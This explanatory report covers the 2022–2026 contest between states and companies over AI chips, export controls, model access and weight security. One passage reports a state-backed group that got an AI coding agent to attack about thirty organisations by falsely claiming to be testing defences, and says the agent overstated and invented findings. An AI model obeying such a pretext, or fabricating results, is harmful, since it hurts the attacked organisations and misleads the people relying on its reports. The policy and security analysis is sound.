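# Who controls, integrates and protects advanced AI: the contest between states and companies, 2022 to 2026

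## What control, integration and protection mean, and how each gives power

Since about 2022, governments have treated advanced artificial intelligence as a source of military and economic power and competed over who may build, buy and run it. The United States and China are the main rivals. A small number of companies, most of them American, own the chips and models that both governments want, so they are also part of the contest. The United States made the first large move in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The dispute has since spread to data centres, to the models and to the terms on which armies and foreign governments may use them.

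The contest is mostly over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in 2026. A state or company gains more power from such a model if it can decide who gets it (control), puts it to work (integration) and can keep rivals from taking or copying it (protection). Different parties hold these abilities at different stages between the chip factory and the user, so it helps to follow one model through every stage.

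### From the chip factory to the ministry

Security staff at a ministry in a country without its own frontier AI developer might want a model that can find flaws in government software before a hostile intelligence service does.

Developers train and run AI models on specialised processors. Nvidia, a Californian company that designs these chips, accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or compute, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with their own chips. Nvidia can refuse to sell to a customer, and the American government can block a foreign sale by requiring an export licence and refusing to grant it. A rival that cannot buy the chips can try to design its own, as the Chinese company Huawei does. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research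 organisation Epoch AI, puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in compute.

Nvidia has no chip factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip for Nvidia and its competitors, though it began some production in the United States in 2025. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company, for the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on a chip. *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from the data vendor WireScreen, lists ASML as the only maker of these machines. Either company could cut off supply to everyone further down the chain, and so could a government with authority over it. A rival can respond by building the industry at home, but this is slow. Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, counts close to $100 billion of Chinese investment in chipmaking through one state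 fund alone, yet WireScreen puts China's share of leading-edge AI-chip fabrication at about 1 per cent in 2025. Huawei also needs memory chips from abroad, and Epoch AI estimates that without them its output could be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028.

Finished chips go into data centres. A data centre's owner can refuse to rent out its chips, and the host government can forbid the owner to serve a given customer. A rival can get around these controls by smuggling chips or by renting them abroad. In smuggling, intermediaries divert chips from legitimate supply, and brokers resell them inside China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute, though its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Renting chips in another country and using them over the internet is called remote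 access. Because of it, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it.

Then the developer trains the model. Software runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the chips and adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. Training takes compute and know-how, and know-how is much harder for others to withhold. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance. Egan notes that the compute needed to reach any given level of capability halves about every eight months, so matching an existing model is much cheaper than being first to reach its level. But the cost of staying at the frontier is rising. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft article from the University of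 Surrey, estimates that it grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year.

Training produces a file containing the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, making the model open-weight, and can then no longer withhold it from anyone. The others guard the weights, because an intruder or disloyal employee who copies them gets the result of the whole training run without paying for it.

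The ministry never sees this file. It sends requests over the internet to servers that run the model for the developer and return answers, an arrangement called API access. The developer can close the ministry's account, and the developer's government can order it to. A rival can also open an account. Anthropic said in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had in effect done this, and had got the company's coding agent to attack roughly thirty organisations by falsely telling it that it was testing defences. The company said a small number of the attacks succeeded. A rival can also collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, a method called distillation.

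The last step happens inside the ministry, where someone has to connect the model to the government's code, check its findings and repair the real flaws. In the espionage case, the agent overstated its findings and invented some, so the hackers had to check them by hand. The ministry's lawyers or the developer's terms of use can stop this work. A rival can't steal it and has to do the same work in its own offices.

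### Why one of the three is not enough

Control is the ability to decide who may obtain or use an AI capability, whether by law, by ownership or by holding a supply that others need. Nearly everyone in the story above has some control, but the ministry has none. Protection means stopping a rival from stealing, copying or diverting the capability. It includes both securing the file that holds the model's weights and checking where chips go after they are sold. Integration means using AI regularly in the operations of an army, a government or a firm, beyond trials and purchases. The ministry will have integrated the model when its staff routinely fix the problems it finds.

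A rival that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3, for example, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running one copy of a model that size takes at least 35 of them. A thief can get 35 chips, and that might be enough for a team of hackers. Serving an army or a national economy takes far more, and so does training a successor once the stolen model has fallen behind. Theft is therefore most useful to a rival that already has compute, or that needs the model for something small and harmful.

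The ministry has the opposite problem. It pays for access and uses the models heavily, but has no say over them. When an American order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski add that these users had no contractual remedy.

A model that nobody uses has no effect, however securely its owner holds it. The same article suggests that the immediate problem in cyber security may be that frontier systems find vulnerabilities faster than organisations can fix them. A ministry with the best model for finding flaws would remain just as exposed if it had nobody to write the patches.

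### Weaponised interdependence

Much of the control described so far belongs to whoever holds a narrow point that others must pass through. The best-known theory of this kind of power predates the AI contest. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) starts from the shape of economic networks. Newcomers tend to connect to the members that already have the most connections, partly because many services become more valuable as more people use them, so a few members become hubs. Businesses build hubs to save money, not for statecraft, but once everyone relies on a hub, it is hard to leave unless the others leave too. Unlike ordinary trade dependence between two countries, a hub also gives leverage over third parties.

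A state with authority over a hub can cut an adversary off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also read the information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. To do either, the state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to give the necessary orders.

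Their two cases show why the second condition matters. SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange payments, served some 11,000 financial institutions by 2016. Because its headquarters are near Brussels, the United States could watch its traffic and shut countries out only if its European allies agreed. The United States needed nobody's agreement to collect information from the internet's main companies and exchange points. But it had no domestic institution through which to demand that they cut another country off, so it had no chokepoint there.

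Chip manufacturing looks much like SWIFT. Almost everyone depends on TSMC and ASML, both are outside the United States, and the US government is most effective when the Taiwanese and Dutch governments cooperate. API access may match the theory even more closely. Every request passes through servers where the developer can inspect it and refuse it, which is how Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in September 2025. American export law can also cover access to a model, so AI has the institution that the internet lacked.

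The comparison is weaker in other respects. A bank cut off from SWIFT loses access at once, but chips already delivered keep working for years, so a chip embargo limits the growth of a country's computing power. The effect can still be severe. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that pace continues, a country that received no more chips would lose more than half of its share of the world's computing power within a year.

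The theory may not apply to models at all. Farrell and Newman exclude goods that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure, and an open-weight model comes close to that description, since anyone who has the file can use it without another party's permission. How much this matters depends on how good the open-weight models are. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models. On that one measure, a government that blocks a rival's access to the closed models sets it back by about half a year, though the rival still needs chips to run the open-weight model.

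The United States does not own all the chokepoints either. In a later essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman wrote that it must now defend itself against powers that have acquired chokepoints of their own. The obvious example is rare earths, metals that industry needs for magnets and electronics. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell cites a speech in which the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said that China had "cornered the market" in them.

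### Who has what in late 2026

Epoch AI's estimates of 27 October 2026, based on customs records and domestic production, put 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there. Older writing often gives the United States about 75 per cent and China 15. Those shares come from a separate Epoch AI list of large computing clusters as of May 2025, so the difference does not show that China's share fell. Woodward and Rogoyski state that two countries control about ninety per cent of the compute behind frontier systems, which matches the older figures. On either count, all other countries together have between a tenth and a fifth.

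Within the United States a few companies own most of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the whole world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 63 per cent early in 2024. They are still buying. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the spending plans that four of them gave investors in October:

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
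| --- | --- |
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

Some of this spending is on things other than AI, and the total strains even these companies. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after such spending, had fallen from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year. Investors could slow the build-up, which no government has tried to do.

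About a dozen companies in two countries develop frontier AI, if China's leading firms are included. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* tracks five of the top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All five belong to American companies, though Google DeepMind has its head office in London. Epoch AI also counts six leading AI firms in China, which together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether those six count as frontier developers depends on how many months behind the leaders a company can be. Epoch AI says most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so a company such as Anthropic is a chokepoint for its customers but depends on the companies that own its chips.

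### Companies as actors and as instruments

In the 2019 theory, a hub is mostly something that states use. SWIFT was a cooperative of banks, and what mattered was which governments could give it orders. AI companies are harder to treat as tools of states because they own the models, choose their customers, write the terms of use and lobby over the laws that bind them. They also know more about their products than any regulator does. Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, therefore describes them as both indispensable partners for states and powerful actors in their own right. He compares roughly $3.3 billion of American federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. He also thinks that such firms could cut a weaker state off from compute or models in a dispute over taxes,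 for example.

States also have strong tools. They license exports, can help protect a company's secrets from foreign spies, and can use their position as large customers to punish a company. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that lets it exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Segal calls the decision an apparent bid to punish the company, and says American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran at the time. He sees less room for such a quarrel in China, where the interests of firms and the state do not always overlap but the Communist Party is in command.

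The companies also want different things from governments. Nvidia gains from every additional buyer, including Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Chinese developers, and a shortage of chips slows those developers down. Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has said that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

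## Controlling chips, October 2022 to May 2025

The bans that Liang complained about began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses, issued rules on advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Companies now needed a licence to sell either to anyone in China, and BIS would refuse applications by default. Many earlier American controls had applied only to named buyers, whereas these covered the whole country, including its universities and online shops.

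### Why officials chose chips and chipmaking machines

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives mostly military reasons for the controls. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, jam radar and design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, as well as to track its own citizens. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim in a speech three weeks earlier. He said the United States had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". If Chinese companies built excellent chatbots, the controls could still succeed in hindering weapons design, but they would have failed to keep the largest possible lead.

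BIS had already tried to stop individual buyers through its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive controlled goods only under licence. By 2015 the list included a Chinese military university that had built two supercomputers with American processors. But a listed buyer can have someone else place the order. Sellers also often can't tell how a chip will be used, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between civilian and defence industry. A country-wide rule doesn't require the seller to know the buyer's purpose.

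Chips are also easier to ban than know-how, because few companies make them and customs officers can count them. Because a ban on finished chips alone would have left China free to make its own, BIS also restricted what companies could supply to Chinese factories able to make advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" meant roughly the 14- to 16-nanometre generation or newer, which the leading factories had reached around 2015. Factories in China owned by companies from the United States or friendly countries could get a case-by-case review.

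The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed in August 2018. It gives BIS power over sales from the United States, resales between foreign countries and some of what Americans do abroad. BIS used that power to control chips that never enter the United States. Under its foreign direct product rules, a chip made in Taiwan falls under American law if the seller knows it is going to China and either the chip or the main equipment in the factory that made it was produced with American software or technology. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rules covered nearly every advanced chip in the world.

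The Act also lets the government control Americans' support for foreign nuclear and missile programmes, even when the goods are not American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told all Americans that helping an advanced Chinese chip factory might amount to such support and would need a licence. ASML ordered its American staff to stop serving customers in China. Some companies objected that BIS was assuming a link to weapons that nobody had shown. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS conceded that some of the work might have nothing to do with weapons, and said companies could make that case in their licence applications.

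The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the 2022 rules into force within two weeks and asked for comments afterwards. US law exempts export controls from the usual duty to consult the public first. Companies complained about the rush, and BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile machines and components. Chinese buyers still got some of that time, because the Dutch and Japanese governments did not restrict their own companies' older machines for printing circuits until mid-2023. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, according to the company's annual reports.

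### The first line, and the chips built around it

To ban advanced chips, BIS first had to define them. Its main measure is a chip's speed, which it later named total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second. The formula doubles it because each step contains two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers involved. Chips perform more operations per second when the numbers are shorter, so multiplying by bit length makes the results roughly comparable. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, its highest score counts. Some chips can run faster by skipping zeros in the data, and companies like to advertise that higher speed, but it doesn't count under the rule.

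Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, its leading AI chip until 2022, lists 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already counts each multiply-add as two operations, so the chip's TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, which is above the 2022 threshold of 4,800. The 8-bit figure of 624 trillion operations per second gives the same TPP.

A chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly pass partial results to each other, and a chip with slow links spends part of its time waiting. The A100's links run at exactly 600. BIS seems to have set both thresholds with this chip in mind, since in August 2022 it had already sent Nvidia an is-informed letter covering the A100 and its successor, the H100. Such a letter is a notice to a single company that it needs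 a licence for named exports.

The controls applied only to chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid them by slowing a chip's links. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it did the same with the H100 and called the result the H800. The H800 kept the H100's full speed, listed on the data sheet as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second without zero-skipping, which gives a TPP of 15,832. Chinese companies could therefore legally buy a chip with more than three times the threshold TPP.

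The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. By then, BIS had come to think that such chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by CSET, an emerging technology research centre at Georgetown University.

### The 2023 revision

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and H800. The revision was due to take effect after 30 days, but Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to apply the new limits to its main AI chips at once.

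Lowering the TPP line further would have closed off the next obvious move, which was to sell more chips that were each a little slower. But as CSET explains, a much lower line would also have caught old data-centre chips and the graphics cards in gaming computers, which BIS had no wish to control. It added a second measure instead:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes every processor die made with modern, non-planar transistors, along with its built-in cache memory, but not separate stacks of memory in the same package. Newer designs fit more computing into each square millimetre, so density is a rough guide to how advanced a chip is. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres and has a density of 6.04. The new density threshold was 5.92, and it applied to any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600. If Nvidia had split the A100 design into three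 equal chips, each would have had a TPP of only 1,664 but the same density, so each would have needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it designed the density limit to preempt future workarounds. Putting several weak chips on one circuit board would not have avoided the limits either, because they applied to the board as a whole.

In a second band below this, a seller had to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping to China, and BIS could object. A data-centre chip fell into this band if it had either a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Its density also had to be under 5.92, the level at which a full licence was required. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, quoted BIS as saying that chips under the 2022 line had still been useful for training AI with military applications.

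Nvidia designed the H20 for these rules. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 threshold. If it uses the H100's 814-square-millimetre die, as chip analysts report, its density is 2.91, below the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia could lower the density by disabling most of a large, modern chip, because the disabled parts still counted towards its area. The rules no longer restricted the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second.

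| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Performance density | Sale to China under 2022 limits | Sale to China under 2023 limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.04 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.04 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.91 | Free | Free |

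The 2023 revision greatly reduced the speed of the chips China could buy. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the B300, Nvidia's best chip of 2025, with the fastest Nvidia chip that could be exported under each set of limits. The B300 had 3.54 times the TPP of the fastest chip allowed under the 2022 limits, and 23.6 times that of the fastest allowed under the stricter 2023 limits, which the paper lists as 2025 rules.

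Those ratios are a better guide to training models than to running them. When a model answers a question, the chip often has to wait for weights from memory, so memory speed can matter more than calculating speed. As Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, the limits on processors did not take memory into account. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads it at about 4 terabytes per second, both higher than the standard H100. In December 2024, BIS restricted sales of advanced memory chips to China, but not sales of memory in the same package as a processor. Huawei therefore had trouble buying memory for its own chips, while its customers could still buy the memory inside an H20. The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

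In its 2023 revision, BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because it feared that chips sent there would end up in China. When deciding on licences for these countries, it also considered where the buyer was headquartered. CSET gives the example of Saudi Arabia, where BIS would probably approve H100s for a subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud but refuse them to a subsidiary of Alibaba. Subsidiaries of Chinese companies also needed a licence in most other countries. But Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from American cloud providers, which CSET expected BIS to address the following year.

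Chinese designers could also send a blueprint to TSMC and have it make a banned chip in Taiwan. They needed a licence, but a factory cannot easily work out a chip's TPP from the design file and mostly relies on what the customer says. BIS told factories to investigate any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. CSET thought this had probably made evasion much harder. A year later TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart, found a processor made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC had apparently produced it for another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei.

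### The AI Diffusion Rule

By the end of 2024 BIS was trying separately to stop smuggling, purchases through overseas subsidiaries and sales to false customers. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, it proposed to regulate the whole market through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide, with exceptions for buyers that the United States trusted, according to Mince (2025) in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*.

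How easily a country could get chips depended on which of three groups it was in. Companies based in the United States or one of 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips for use in any of those countries almost without limit. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could expect to be refused. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, were in a middle group.

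Each country in the middle group had a basic allowance of 790 million TPP for the three years to the end of 2027. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that is about 49,900 chips. For comparison, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 H100s at a single site in Memphis in 2024. A government could double its allowance by signing a security agreement with Washington. Small buyers were exempt up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, so the cap would not have affected most universities and ordinary firms.

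Companies with approved data-centre security could go well beyond that limit. A company based in a middle-group country could have up to about 320,000 H100s in a single country by the end of 2027. To build abroad without a licence for each shipment, the large American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside the top group and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. The limits would have kept most of the world's AI computing power in the United States and its closest allies, whoever owned it.

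The rule also contained the first American export control on AI models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level that few if any had reached at the time. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, since guarding them would have achieved little. Companies storing controlled weights abroad would also have had to meet security standards. Foreign customers could have used a model over the internet without a licence under 4E091, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. The June 2026 order that Woodward and Rogoyski describe went further and covered the release of two models to any foreign person.

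Nvidia criticised the rule the day it came out. Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, called it "misguided" and said officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret. He argued that it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers, fail to make anyone safer and push other countries towards alternative suppliers. Nvidia would also have lost sales, since many of its fastest-growing customers were in the countries facing a cap.

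Several of those countries were American allies, and they objected. The top group included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, although all 27 share a single market. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, issued a statement the same day saying that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Poland, a NATO member that spends heavily on American weapons, was among the 17 left out, and its digital minister protested. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later urged the new administration to drop the caps on friendly countries. He warned that customers who could not count on American chips would turn to Chinese ones.

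China had few chips to offer in early 2025, which weakened Nvidia's argument about alternatives. Huawei could not make enough even for Chinese buyers. But governments plan data centres years ahead, so a US cap gave them a reason to look for other suppliers whether or not Huawei could deliver that year.

The rule also had supporters in the industry, including Anthropic, which backed it in April 2025 and asked the government to tighten the exemption for small buyers. Anthropic cited smuggling cases in which chips were hidden in a false pregnancy bump or packed with live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales".

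The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies 120 days to prepare, and a year for some of the security terms. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), advised clients to start at once because it expected the concerns behind the rule to keep motivating officials under President Trump. But on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The agency promised a replacement and a formal notice of repeal but gave no date for either, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The caps never took effect, so nobody knows whether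 they would have worked. The rules of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force.

### DeepSeek as a test

While companies were still reading the Diffusion Rule, many investors decided that chip controls had failed. DeepSeek had released a model called V3 in December 2024, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, which was built on V3 and matched OpenAI's o1. Word spread that R1 had cost less than $6 million. On 27 January Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered.

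The $6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. The company used 2,048 H800s, which had slowed links between chips and which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. The main training run took 2.664 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour). Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million GPU hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

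The chip hours DeepSeek reported are believable, though some American commentators suspected it of hiding its real chip use. V3 activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Over the reported hours, each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of its rated speed on 16-bit numbers and a sixth of its rated speed on the 8-bit numbers that V3 used for much of the work. Neither fraction is unusually high for a large training run. Training V3 took about a thirtieth of the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights began.

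The cost figure covers much less than most people assumed. DeepSeek wrote in the same report that it excludes earlier research and experiments on the design and the data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase price of the chips, because DeepSeek calculated it as if the chips were rented. At $30,000 each, a commonly reported price for this class of chip, 2,048 of them would cost about $61 million. The figure does not include R1 either. DeepSeek published R1's training cost only in September 2025, in *Nature*, as 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at the same hourly price. That covers only the extra training that turned V3 into R1, though newspapers quickly reported it, too, as the price of a leading model.

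DeepSeek owned more chips than it used for V3. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the controls began, and DeepSeek later acknowledged using A100s for preparatory work on R1. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 H100-family chips, including H800s and H20s. DeepSeek has never published a full inventory. Nvidia said at the time that the chips used for DeepSeek's models complied with the export rules.

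Critics of the controls have a strong case in DeepSeek. The 2022 rule was meant to hold back Chinese AI, but this small Chinese company came within months of the American leaders using a chip that Nvidia had slowed to comply with the rule. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processing blocks for managing communication and arranged the work so that chips calculated while their data was in transit. This recovered much of the speed lost to the slow links, and DeepSeek published its methods, so others could use them. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat DeepSeek as an example of restrictions encouraging innovation. They compare the controls with Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which failed to stop the machines spreading to America and continental Europe. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further in May 2025 and called the controls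 "a failure", saying that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. Nvidia wanted that market back, and a loss of sales to Chinese rivals doesn't show whether China had more computing power or less.

Defenders of the controls respond that the rules had hardly begun to work when DeepSeek trained its models. The A100s were in China before the rules were in place. The H800s were sold legally for only about seven months, but the H20 remained legal, and a company that wanted better chips could rent them abroad or buy them from smugglers. Chips last for years, so a model trained in 2024 reflects what its maker could buy in 2021 and 2023 more than what it could buy in 2024.

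Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, added in a January 2025 essay that V3's cost was roughly what one should have expected for a good model. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold each year, so matching the American models of a year before should cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be somewhat worse than those models, enough to halve the expected cost again, to about an eighth. At the slower rate of improvement that Egan gives, a halving every eight months, the expected cost is closer to a sixth. Amodei also had an interest in the outcome, since tighter controls would slow his company's competitors. But his argument explains why a cheap model need not make chips less valuable. If each dollar of computing buys more, a company with ten times as many chips gets ten times the benefit, and it can copy DeepSeek's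 published methods.

The defence is persuasive about V3 but less so about the policy as a whole. V3 was trained on thousands of good American chips, so it cannot show that a Chinese company could do without them. It does show that the 2022 rule failed to keep such chips from Chinese companies, as BIS had largely concluded when it rewrote the rule in 2023. Defenders of the controls also have to explain when the controls would start to hold Chinese developers back. If the answer is always a few years away, no evidence could count against the policy. One fair test would be whether Chinese developers fell further behind once models needed far more chips than V3 did and the H800s had aged. The gaps reported since then come from different tasks and can't be read as a single trend.

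None of this is much evidence of how the controls affected weapons, which were the reason BIS gave for them in 2022. CSET called the effect on China's military an open question in 2023, and a private company's chatbot did not resolve that question.

In February 2025, soon after R1 made it famous, DeepSeek stopped letting customers add credit to their accounts for about three weeks because it did not have enough server capacity. Chip controls could have caused the shortage, but DeepSeek had gained millions of new users within a few weeks, and American companies that the controls don't affect have also run short of capacity after popular releases.

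## Keeping model weights from being stolen, 2024 to 2026

A company that can't get enough chips to train a frontier model may still have enough to run one, which gives it a reason to steal the weights. American export rules did little to prevent such theft. The Diffusion Rule's security standards for weights never took effect, so developers were mostly responsible for protecting their own models.

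### Why weights are hard to guard

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such a model requires chips, data and methods comparable to the original developer's. A thief who has the weights needs only a description of the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the chips to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

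Model weights are valuable but hard to lock up. A model brings in money only while chips are running it, so the developer has to load the weights onto many machines. Researchers also need access, and some customers run models in their own data centres. According to *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

Two well-known leaks began with people who had permission to have a copy. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone soon posted the weights online. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral leaked, and the company blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

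RAND nevertheless considers weights easier to protect than a developer's other secrets, such as a model's architecture, which an engineer can remember and many colleagues need to know. The weights fill terabytes, and hardly anyone needs to read the whole file.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, national security agencies and the security industry. It listed 38 kinds of attack in nine categories, including exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, breaking in, tampering with the supply chain and bribing staff. Strong protection against one doesn't make up for weak protection against another, so each of RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) combines many measures.

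| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers of defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and company insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their standard operations | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | 8 |

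A layer counts as independent only if it would hold even after all the others had failed. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

Most of the defences begin with keeping fewer copies of the weights. At SL3 the developer stores the weights in a few central places, and no more than 20 people can copy them. Each new copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Everyone else works through restricted interfaces, which are programs that accept a request and return a result without showing the weights. A more flexible interface is more useful to researchers but reveals more, so the security team must review every interface.

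Restricted interfaces also help against insiders, whom many of the experts considered a major risk. SL3 adds background checks for all employees, extensive screening every six months for those with access, and a second person's approval for changes to sensitive code. At SL4, people with direct access go through a programme like the one the American government uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons. RAND cites a Pentagon study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that others had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases.

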